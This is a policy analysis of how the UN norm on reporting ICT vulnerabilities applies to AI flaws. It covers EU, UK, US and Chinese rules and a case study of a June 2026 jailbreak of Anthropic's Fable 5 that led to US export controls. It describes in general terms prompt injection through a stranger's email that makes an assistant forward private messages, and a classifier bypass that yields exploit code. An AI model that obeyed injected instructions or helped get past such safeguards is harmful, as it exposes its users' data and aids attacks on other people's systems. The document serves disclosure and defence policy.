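The UK government also has a voluntary code of practice on the cyber security of AI, which it wants to use in developing a global standard. It says the code responds to security threats to AI "systems and models", so the subject includes models themselves as well as the software around them. The 2021 UN guidance refers states to technical standards, so a standard based on the British code could influence how governments apply the norm, even if nobody mentions the norm while writing the standard.

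### The July 2026 guide to disclosure programmes

The guide that CISA and its partners published in July 2026 contains no advice on prompt injection, jailbreaks or trained models. The NCSC, one of the partners, had helped write the advice on safeguard bypasses ten months earlier, so the omission can't be due to ignorance. The agencies may regard jailbreaks as a separate subject, or may have wanted a guide that applies to any technology.

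Parts of the guidance still help with AI flaws. The agencies refer vendors to the CVE rules to decide whether a report should get a CVE number, and those rules forbid the organizations that assign the numbers (CNAs) to refuse one just because a product uses AI. The agencies also count "other mitigating controls", such as configuration changes, as appropriate remediations. If states understand "remedies" in norm 13(j) the same way, an approval step that stops the assistant from sending mail is a remedy.

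The agencies want vendors to avoid blanket restrictions on disclosure, such as non-disclosure agreements. Some AI developers impose these restrictions on people who report jailbreaks. A government could quote the guide to argue for looser terms, although a developer might reply that the agencies were writing about software bugs.

The guide is harder to apply to the leaked training text. The agencies suggest that a vendor may forbid researchers to copy data from a system, which would rule out the extraction needed to prove such a leak. They also accept that researchers may exploit a flaw as far as needed to confirm it. A vendor that adopted both suggestions would need to say how much text a researcher may extract.

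None of this guidance has legal force. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, calls the guide soft law and says it changes no statute under which a researcher might face prosecution. The week the guide came out, the British government told the House of Lords that a defence for researchers under the Computer Misuse Act belonged in a bill it had yet to publish. Someone who tests a chatbot in Britain without permission has to rely on the company's goodwill, regardless of what British agencies recommend.

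*Policy Pulse* also describes Gold Eagle, a voluntary American clearinghouse that the White House announced the day before the guide. Operators of critical infrastructure and open-source projects use it to coordinate scans, check findings and decide which patches to distribute first. It would suit the bug in the assistant's loading code but would be less useful for a flaw that has no patch.

### How the EU defines a vulnerability

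The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that a cyber threat can exploit. "Susceptibility" describes a model's tendency to follow instructions in a stranger's email well. Like the ISO/IEC definition, this one does not require that the weakness come from faulty code or have a fix.

An earlier EU law, the Cybersecurity Act of 2019, defines "cyber threat" to cover events that could harm networks and information systems, their users and "other persons". A lawyer could argue that this includes a jailbreak used to write a fraudulent letter, because the letter's recipient is one of those "other persons". But the definition joins the three with "and", so another lawyer could argue that a threat must also affect a system.

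Recital 51 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the law, also refers to "AI specific vulnerabilities such as data poisoning or adversarial attacks". These examples are attacks, but the term evidently covers the weaknesses that make them possible. The recital concerns high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes software for sorting job applications and probably excludes an ordinary email assistant.

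Article 15 of the EU's AI Act has a longer list for the same systems. Their makers must, where appropriate, guard against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to make a model err, attacks on confidentiality and "model flaws". These requirements do not apply yet. Prompt injection isn't named, but an email written to mislead a model seems to be an input designed to make it err. Leaked training text fits under confidentiality.

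Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI product that meets the Act's security requirements can also count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, provided its maker's declaration demonstrates the necessary level of protection. This arrangement would make little sense if the Cyber Resilience Act covered only conventional bugs. It is the clearest sign in any of these laws that a government regards weaknesses in models as part of ordinary product security.

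The two laws give weaker support for treating jailbreaks as vulnerabilities. Their passages on AI-specific vulnerabilities refer to attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change how a system behaves. The stranger who sends the injected email is an unauthorised third party, but the user who talks the assistant into writing a fraudulent letter isn't obviously one, because he has an account and permission to use the assistant. Google reaches a similar result in its reward programme based on who is harmed.

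### Whether the injected email triggers a report

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to products, so whether it covers the company's assistant depends partly on how the company delivers it. The table applies the European Commission's July 2026 guidance, as summarised by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, to the assistant and to a model on its own.

| What the user gets | Does the Act cover it? |
|---|---|
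| A website that she opens in a browser | Usually not |
| A browser extension that she installs | Yes |
| A phone app that relies on the company's servers | Yes, including the company's own remote software if the app needs it |
| A set of model weights without other software | Unclear |

Model weights may not count as software under the Cyber Resilience Act, which defines software as "computer code". The Commission's draft guidance of March 2026 says this generally means instructions that a processor executes or source code in a programming language (European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026)). Weights are numbers that such code uses. This hardly matters when a company sells weights inside an app, because the app is a product and the Act covers weaknesses of the product as a whole.

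Suppose a customer in France has the phone app, and a stranger's email makes it forward her private messages. The maker would probably have to report this. It must report a vulnerability that is "actively exploited". For that, the evidence has to show reliably that someone malicious used the vulnerability against a system whose owner hadn't allowed it, and the customer never gave the stranger permission. Under Recital 68, the attack should also have caused a security breach affecting users or other people, and the loss of private messages is one.

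The company would send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation and a fuller notification within 72 hours, including any steps users can take to protect themselves. Both go to a national response team and to ENISA through a single platform. A final report is due within 14 days after "a corrective or mitigating measure" becomes available. Adding an approval step would count as such a measure, so the company can't delay the report until prompt injection is fully fixed. It must also inform affected users, and the response team may do so if the company is slow.

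In practice, the attack is hard to notice because the messages leave from the victim's own account and look like hers. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), a company becomes aware once an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty. A company that keeps few records of what its assistant reads and does may never reach that certainty.

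The duty could be weaker still because, according to Addleshaw Goddard, companies need not report a vulnerability if they knew before 11 September 2026 that attackers were exploiting it. If the vulnerability is the model's general tendency to obey injected instructions, a company could argue that it has known of such attacks for years and never has to report one. That argument fails for a new product if each application's unsafe design is a separate vulnerability. The Act's definitions don't settle how to count vulnerabilities, a problem CNAs also face when deciding how many CVE numbers to assign.

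The assistant's maker licenses its model from an AI developer, and the Act puts most of the duties on the maker. The maker has to report a weakness in another company's component to the authorities only if somebody has exploited it in the maker's own product. It must also tell whoever maintains the component, unless it can confirm that they already know. Every major developer knows that models sometimes follow injected instructions, so only a new technique would be worth passing on. A developer that only hosts the model may have no duty to the authorities, since the European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) exclude cloud services that are not part of someone's product.

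A jailbreak would probably not trigger a report. The user who obtains a fraudulent letter has harmed its recipient, but that harm is hard to describe as a security breach. If the model runs on his own computer, he also owns the system, so he is unlikely to be acting without the owner's permission. The leaked training text is more likely than a jailbreak to require a report when a malicious actor extracts it from the company's servers, because recital 68 counts breaches that affect people other than the product's users.

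The Commission has given no definite answer on any of this. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the Commission's guidance is not binding and leaves the overlap with the AI Act to possible later guidance. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) expects authorities enforcing the Cyber Resilience Act to consult the guidance anyway. For now, a cautious company would report an exploited injection.

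It would also have to consider the rest of the Act, which applies from December 2027. Recital 54 refers to selling products without "known exploitable vulnerabilities" that might affect their security. Taken literally, this could keep every email assistant based on a language model off the European market. But under the guidance, according to Orrick, a company can sell a product with some remaining risk if it has addressed that risk sufficiently. Otherwise, it may have to change the product's design, functions or purpose. An assistant that can't send mail without approval might pass, while one that acts on its own might not.

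*Vulnerability Coordination* (2024), an academic study of the Act, compares the EU's term for exploited flaws with the American notion of "known exploited" vulnerabilities. CISA and its partners describe CVE records as a prerequisite for the US government's response to vulnerabilities, but the EU's definition doesn't mention them. An exploited injection with no CVE number might therefore have to be reported in the EU but fall outside the American system.

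### Why China's reporting rules are controversial

Since September 2021, China has required companies that learn of a security vulnerability in their hardware or software to report it within two days to a platform run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. This applies even if no one has exploited the vulnerability. Researchers normally may not publish a vulnerability before the company has a fix, and they may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker.

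China's vulnerability reporting rules don't define a vulnerability, so they neither include nor exclude prompt injection. But an email assistant is software, so a cautious Chinese company would probably report a serious injection flaw in one. China also has separate rules for AI agents. According to *Policy Pulse*, these took effect in July 2026 and require more human approval for agent actions with greater consequences, as well as registration with regulators for agents in certain high-risk sectors. Human approval is a mitigation for injected email, so China has made one compulsory without classifying the flaw as a vulnerability.

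Whether compulsory reporting carries out norm 13(j) is disputed. The arguments in favour of compulsory reporting are that the norm doesn't specify who should receive reports, that the 2021 guidance calls for vulnerabilities to be "addressed quickly", and that a ministry that hears about a flaw early can warn hospitals and power companies. Critics object that the ministry also receives details of unpatched flaws, which the state's intelligence services could use. They also object to the ban on telling foreigners, which is hard to reconcile with the guidance's aim that national response teams help one another.

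Some of this criticism applies to the EU, which also compels companies to report flaws before a fix exists. But the European duty is much narrower. It covers only vulnerabilities that attackers are already using, and recital 68 exempts those found through good-faith research. In exceptional circumstances, a response team can also delay passing a report to its counterparts. The Act does not stop researchers from telling a foreign developer or government what they have found.

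The objection is more serious for AI flaws. A government that receives a report about the photo viewer has an advantage until people install the patch, but a working prompt injection that developers can only make less reliable may give it an advantage for years. A report that described the weakness and the recommended protection, but left out the attacker's text, would give the government most of what it needs to warn people and much less to exploit. For this reason, the EU sensibly asks only for the "general nature" of the exploit in its 72-hour notification.

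### Government decisions to keep a flaw secret

Intelligence agencies also find vulnerabilities and sometimes keep them secret to use for spying. In 2017, the United States published the charter of its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which officials from several agencies weigh the benefit of telling the vendor about a flaw against the benefit of keeping it secret. Britain described a similar process in 2018, with a presumption in favour of disclosure. The 2021 UN guidance suggests policies of this kind.

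The American charter defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness in an information system or its components, including security procedures and internal controls, that someone could exploit or that could affect confidentiality, integrity or availability. The bug in the loading code clearly meets this definition, as does a weakness that lets a stranger's email trigger outgoing messages from an application. A model's training to refuse might count as an internal control, in which case the jailbreak would qualify too.

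Other terms in the charter narrow this considerably. A flaw enters the process only if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. It is already publicly known that language models can follow injected instructions, so officials would review only a new technique or an unknown flaw in a particular product, not the general weakness. The charter also excludes misuse of a device's available features and the discovery that a system lacks built-in security by design. An agency could class many jailbreaks as misuse of features. It might even argue that a model's failure to separate instructions from data is a missing security feature, not a flaw for review.

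An intelligence agency might discover wording that reliably makes a popular assistant forward its user's mail. The agency could use this to spy on foreign officials, but it would be extremely dangerous if criminals found it. One of the charter's considerations is how likely the vendor is to produce an effective patch after disclosure, which usually favours telling the vendor about an ordinary bug. If the developer can only make the injection less reliable, however, the agency has an argument for staying silent, even though companies that build on the model could protect their users by requiring approval before the assistant forwards mail. That argument would be much weaker if officials counted such changes to applications as patches.

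CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent suggests that governments disclose some AI flaws quickly, but it is poor evidence of what intelligence agencies do. CAISI was testing the product with OpenAI's cooperation, and the charter exempts research findings that people intend to disclose rapidly. When agencies find flaws in secret, they don't publish most of their decisions about them.

### Practice that doesn't cite the norm

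Lawyers who interpret a treaty can consider how the parties have since applied it, if that practice shows they agree on its meaning. Norm 13(j) isn't a treaty, but the same caution makes sense because a government may encourage reports about AI flaws for reasons unconnected with the UN. The EU's legislators justified the reporting duty partly as a way to protect the internal market, and OpenAI and Anthropic invited government testers because they wanted better safeguards. The accounts by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI don't mention the norm, and neither does the joint guide.

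These rules can show that a reading of the norm is workable. A government that thinks "ICT vulnerabilities" includes AI-specific weaknesses can point out that EU legislation for 27 countries already uses the word that way. The EU's reports on mitigating measures are a good answer to the objection that nobody can share remedies for flaws without a patch. The case is strongest for the injected email, which fits the EU's definition and which the NCSC calls a vulnerability. It is weaker for jailbreaks, because British officials prefer another term for them and the US government used export controls when it acted on one in June 2026.

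The practice also comes from a small group of wealthy countries and China, while the norm is addressed to every UN member. A country with no AI developers and a small incident response team might reasonably doubt that it agreed to anything when the EU passed its laws.

Governments could give the practice more weight with little effort. Britain could list its advice on safeguard bypasses among the steps it takes under norm 13(j), for example in the kind of national position that Colombia wants states to publish. Other states would then have a specific claim to accept or reject.

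## The June 2026 jailbreak that led to export controls

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models three days after their release. It had never used export controls against an AI model before. It acted because researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way past the safeguards, for one of the models. Jailbreaks are the kind of flaw that fits least easily into norm 13(j).

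### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two models share an underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Only a small number of trusted organisations could use Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers that block requests for potentially harmful help with hacking.

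Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite those safeguards. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other developers. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

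Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat.

The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It required Anthropic to get the government's approval before any foreign national could use either model. US export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

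Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the legal ground for the order was "very shaky" and that the Commerce Department had relied on powers not designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

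The jailbreak was probably not the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had also lost trust in Anthropic after it added about 50 organisations to an approved list of 111 that could use Mythos. One was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. According to Fortune (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations with the company. Anthropic and the administration were also fighting over military use of the company's models. Amazon's report prompted the order, but another company with the same jailbreak might have had more time to respond.

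### How serious the jailbreak was

Officials said little in public about what the jailbreak let people do. A source familiar with their thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that the order would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. White House adviser David Sacks wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had "refused" to do either, according to a Reuters report carried by Business Recorder. These complaints are about the company's response and don't show how much an attacker could have gained.

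One official did give Axios a more general reason. The administration did not regard other models as national security threats, because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On this view, even a small gap in the safeguards is alarming if the model is dangerous enough. The treatment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fits this explanation. In April 2026 the British testing institute AISI found a universal jailbreak for that model within six hours, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Washington did not put export controls on GPT-5.5.

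Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. In its statement of 12 June, it said the demonstration it had reviewed identified "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities", which other public models could find without any bypass. When Anthropic later tested this claim, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. All eight models it tested could reproduce the exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's least capable models.

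The other models' success is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report would have been of little use to attackers. It is weaker evidence about what else the jailbreak could have produced, because Amazon's test flaws may just have been easy to find. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and reviewed the report at Anthropic's request, wrote that Amazon had used published flaws and others it had planted in new code. Someone using the same jailbreak on a bank's software might have been looking for flaws that only a Mythos-class model could find. Anthropic maintains that the jailbreak exposed no such ability, but describes no test on harder material.

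The exploit code also complicates Anthropic's account. On 12 June the company mentioned only the identification of flaws. But *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, published by Axios, cited people familiar with Amazon's concerns, who said these centred on Fable 5's ability to write "proofs of concept", meaning code that demonstrates an attack. When Anthropic disclosed the one example on 30 June, it described the finding as routine defensive work. Yet in July it included exploit development in a published list of tasks its classifiers should block. The two positions are compatible, since a user can get a forbidden kind of answer and learn nothing new from it. They also explain why Amazon and Anthropic could read the same report so differently.

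Moussouris went further than Anthropic. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that Amazon had not bypassed a guardrail at all, because defenders need AI to repair bugs and test the repairs. She wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse for defence. She is well qualified to judge because she co-wrote the international standards for vulnerability disclosure, and she also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. But Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, and when she wrote, she believed no other outside expert had read the report.

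Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter against the controls. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by 16 June. They argued that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Moussouris, who also signed, says her fellow signatories had not read Amazon's report, so the letter is poor evidence about this jailbreak. Many of them used other models at work, however, which makes the letter better evidence about what those models could already do.

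### The classifier that Anthropic added

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier that targets the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks "the specific technique" in over 99% of cases.

That figure leaves out techniques Amazon didn't report, and Peng and colleagues found that classifiers usually do best on attacks like those they were trained on. Anthropic gives no separate figure for altered versions of Amazon's technique, or for an attacker who keeps adjusting requests after each refusal. It also expects people to find more jailbreaks for Fable 5, including some harmful ones.

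Even when the classifier blocks a request, the user may still get the information, because Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic's tests showed that it could find the same flaws. The classifier therefore mainly restricts access to Fable 5's greater skill. This makes sense if the skill is the danger, but it would do little to satisfy an official who objected to the answers in Amazon's report.

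The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted that any attempted fix would have this kind of side effect, and complained after the models returned of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders". In the terms of norm 13(j), the classifier is a mitigation, but it also hinders defenders.

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, reviewed the safeguards before the controls were lifted, Tom's Hardware reported. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new versions and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. If its researchers found the original safeguards that strong, the order was probably not based on a technical finding that they were weak in general.

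### A severity scale for jailbreaks

There was no agreed way to measure how severe the jailbreak was. In early July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale uses four factors to assign a jailbreak one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

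| Factor | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Other tools or weaker models do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of target or attack does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many different ones |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort turns the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
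| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

An assessor adds the four scores to get an initial level. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy it is to use. Otherwise, the assessor can raise the initial level but not lower it, for example if nobody can mitigate the jailbreak soon. A flaw that is hard to fix therefore counts as more serious on this scale, but it might not count as a vulnerability on the narrow reading of norm 13(j).

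*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes Anthropic's examples of the extremes. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, while getting a model to produce an SQL injection example of the kind found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a flaw in very widely used logging software, to show how the level can change over time. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large, because the attacker would have had a way into a huge number of undefended systems. If the model found the same flaw today, the gain would be zero, because every scanner detects it.

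CVSS, the usual scale for software flaws, measures harm to the affected system, and a jailbreak usually causes none. The CJS scale instead measures what the jailbreak newly allows an attacker to do to other people's systems. A jailbreak's score can therefore drop to CJS-0 without a fix if another developer releases an equally capable model with no safeguards. The same technique also scores lower on discoverability if the finder reports it confidentially than if she posts it online.

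Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the proposal as a sign that AI developers have reached a conclusion that people who manage software vulnerabilities reached years ago. But Anthropic drafted the scale just after a dispute in which its main argument was that the jailbreak added nothing to existing tools. If that argument is right, Amazon's finding scores zero for capability gain and is only informational. An official concerned about what Fable 5 might have done next would want an assessor to test the technique on harder targets before giving that score. Amazon helped draft the scale, which is some protection against it suiting only Anthropic.

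The scale also covers only cyber jailbreaks. A jailbreak that produced working malware would get a rating, but the email assistant's fraudulent letter probably would not, because fraud without malware is outside the scope of Fable 5's cyber classifiers. This roughly matches the limit the norm's purpose clause suggests.

The idea has since spread beyond Anthropic's partners. On 10 November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed a CVSS-style rating based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment.

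### Proposals for handling the next report

Alongside the scale, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for vulnerability reports, where researchers can submit potential cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It also announced a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promised to start deploying mitigations as soon as it confirmed the severity.

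This deals with the company's side of the problem, but in June the government had no procedure of its own for judging a jailbreak. Ben Hayum proposes one in his CNAS analysis. CAISI and the NSA would meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. The two agencies would also run a permanent process for new reports. They would reproduce the jailbreak and variants of it, try it on other companies' models, judge how severe it was, share the information within the government and authorise public disclosure.

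Hayum would rate jailbreaks on four axes. Universality and diffusion resemble Anthropic's breadth and discoverability. "Unlocks" measures how dangerous the resulting material is, including whether people could already get it elsewhere. Depth has no close equivalent on the CJS scale. It distinguishes a jailbreak that works for one question from one that keeps working while an AI agent carries out a long task. The distinction matters for hacking because an attack on a company's network can take many steps.

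The government's response would depend on the rating. It could range from a patch to identity checks for users to cutting off public access. Officials could also protect the likely targets, for example by helping hospitals secure their networks if a jailbreak had made attacks on them easier. Protecting targets is useful when nobody can fix the model, and it would also help against attackers who use a different one.

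This process would have been useful in June. If officials had tried Amazon's technique on GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 before acting, they would have known whether Fable 5 gave attackers anything extra. Trying it on harder targets would also have tested Anthropic's claim more rigorously than Anthropic appears to have done. The proposal's weakness is that researchers might have to wait for officials' permission to publish, which ordinary coordinated disclosure doesn't require. Hayum doesn't explain what would happen if the agencies refused permission to publish a jailbreak that a company had failed to address.

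A federal clearinghouse for vulnerabilities was already planned in June, and Axios expected it to sort reports of jailbreaks and prompt injections. The White House launched it in July as Gold Eagle, and Anthropic has promised to take part, but Moussouris's summary of its work doesn't mention jailbreaks. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House also announced a framework in August for evaluating the most capable models, but decided not to publish it. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the framework contains a procedure for jailbreaks.

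### The case compared with norm 13(j)

The US government treated a jailbreak as a security matter because it might help people attack computer systems. This suggests that governments don't see jailbreaks only as a problem of offensive content. But the Commerce Department acted under export law, and the accounts by Anthropic, Axios, and Herrera and Nolan don't mention the UN norm, so the order doesn't show that Washington considers jailbreaks to be "ICT vulnerabilities". A government can also restrict exports of a product that has no vulnerability, if the product is dangerous enough.

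Amazon's first step was close to what the norm recommends. The researchers found a flaw and told the company that could address it, and they didn't publish the technique. The norm's wording also allows telling a government, and White House officials encouraged Jassy to do so. But his call came within two days of the model's release, so Anthropic had far less time to respond to the private report before the call than the 45 days that CISA allows an unresponsive vendor.

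The outcome could discourage companies from reporting jailbreaks in a supplier's model, since they now know that telling the US government may cause everyone, including their own staff, to lose access to it. Some Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched", and others regretted that they had never got to use Fable 5. A competitor, however, might eagerly report a rival's jailbreaks for the same reason. The norm asks states to encourage *responsible* reporting, which officials could recognise more easily if they had a published way to judge how severe a jailbreak is.

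Anthropic shared its mitigation with the US government, which tested it. Anthropic also told the public that a new classifier existed and what drawbacks it had for users, but not how another developer could build one. Anthropic says it will notify the "appropriate government counterparts" of significant jailbreaks in future and let them test its new safeguards. It made this promise under a heading about the US government and didn't mention any other state.

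It is less clear whether other developers should have received a report. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) warns that researchers often report a flaw to one developer but not to others whose systems it affects. Anthropic tested models from OpenAI and Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi, but doesn't say whether it or Amazon contacted either company. Anthropic says those models found the flaws without a bypass, so their developers may have had no safeguard to repair. They might still have wanted to know that a government had treated the same behaviour in a rival's product as a national security threat.

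Other states received the least information and help. The British institute had tested Fable 5 before its release, so Britain knew something about its safeguards. Other governments would have learned of the jailbreak mainly from the news, when their citizens lost access. The order also cut off foreign organisations that had been using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws in their own software. The second half of norm 13(j) recommends sharing remedies, but the United States withheld this tool from its allies, and the public record contains no notice to them about what the jailbreak did or how to protect their systems against it.
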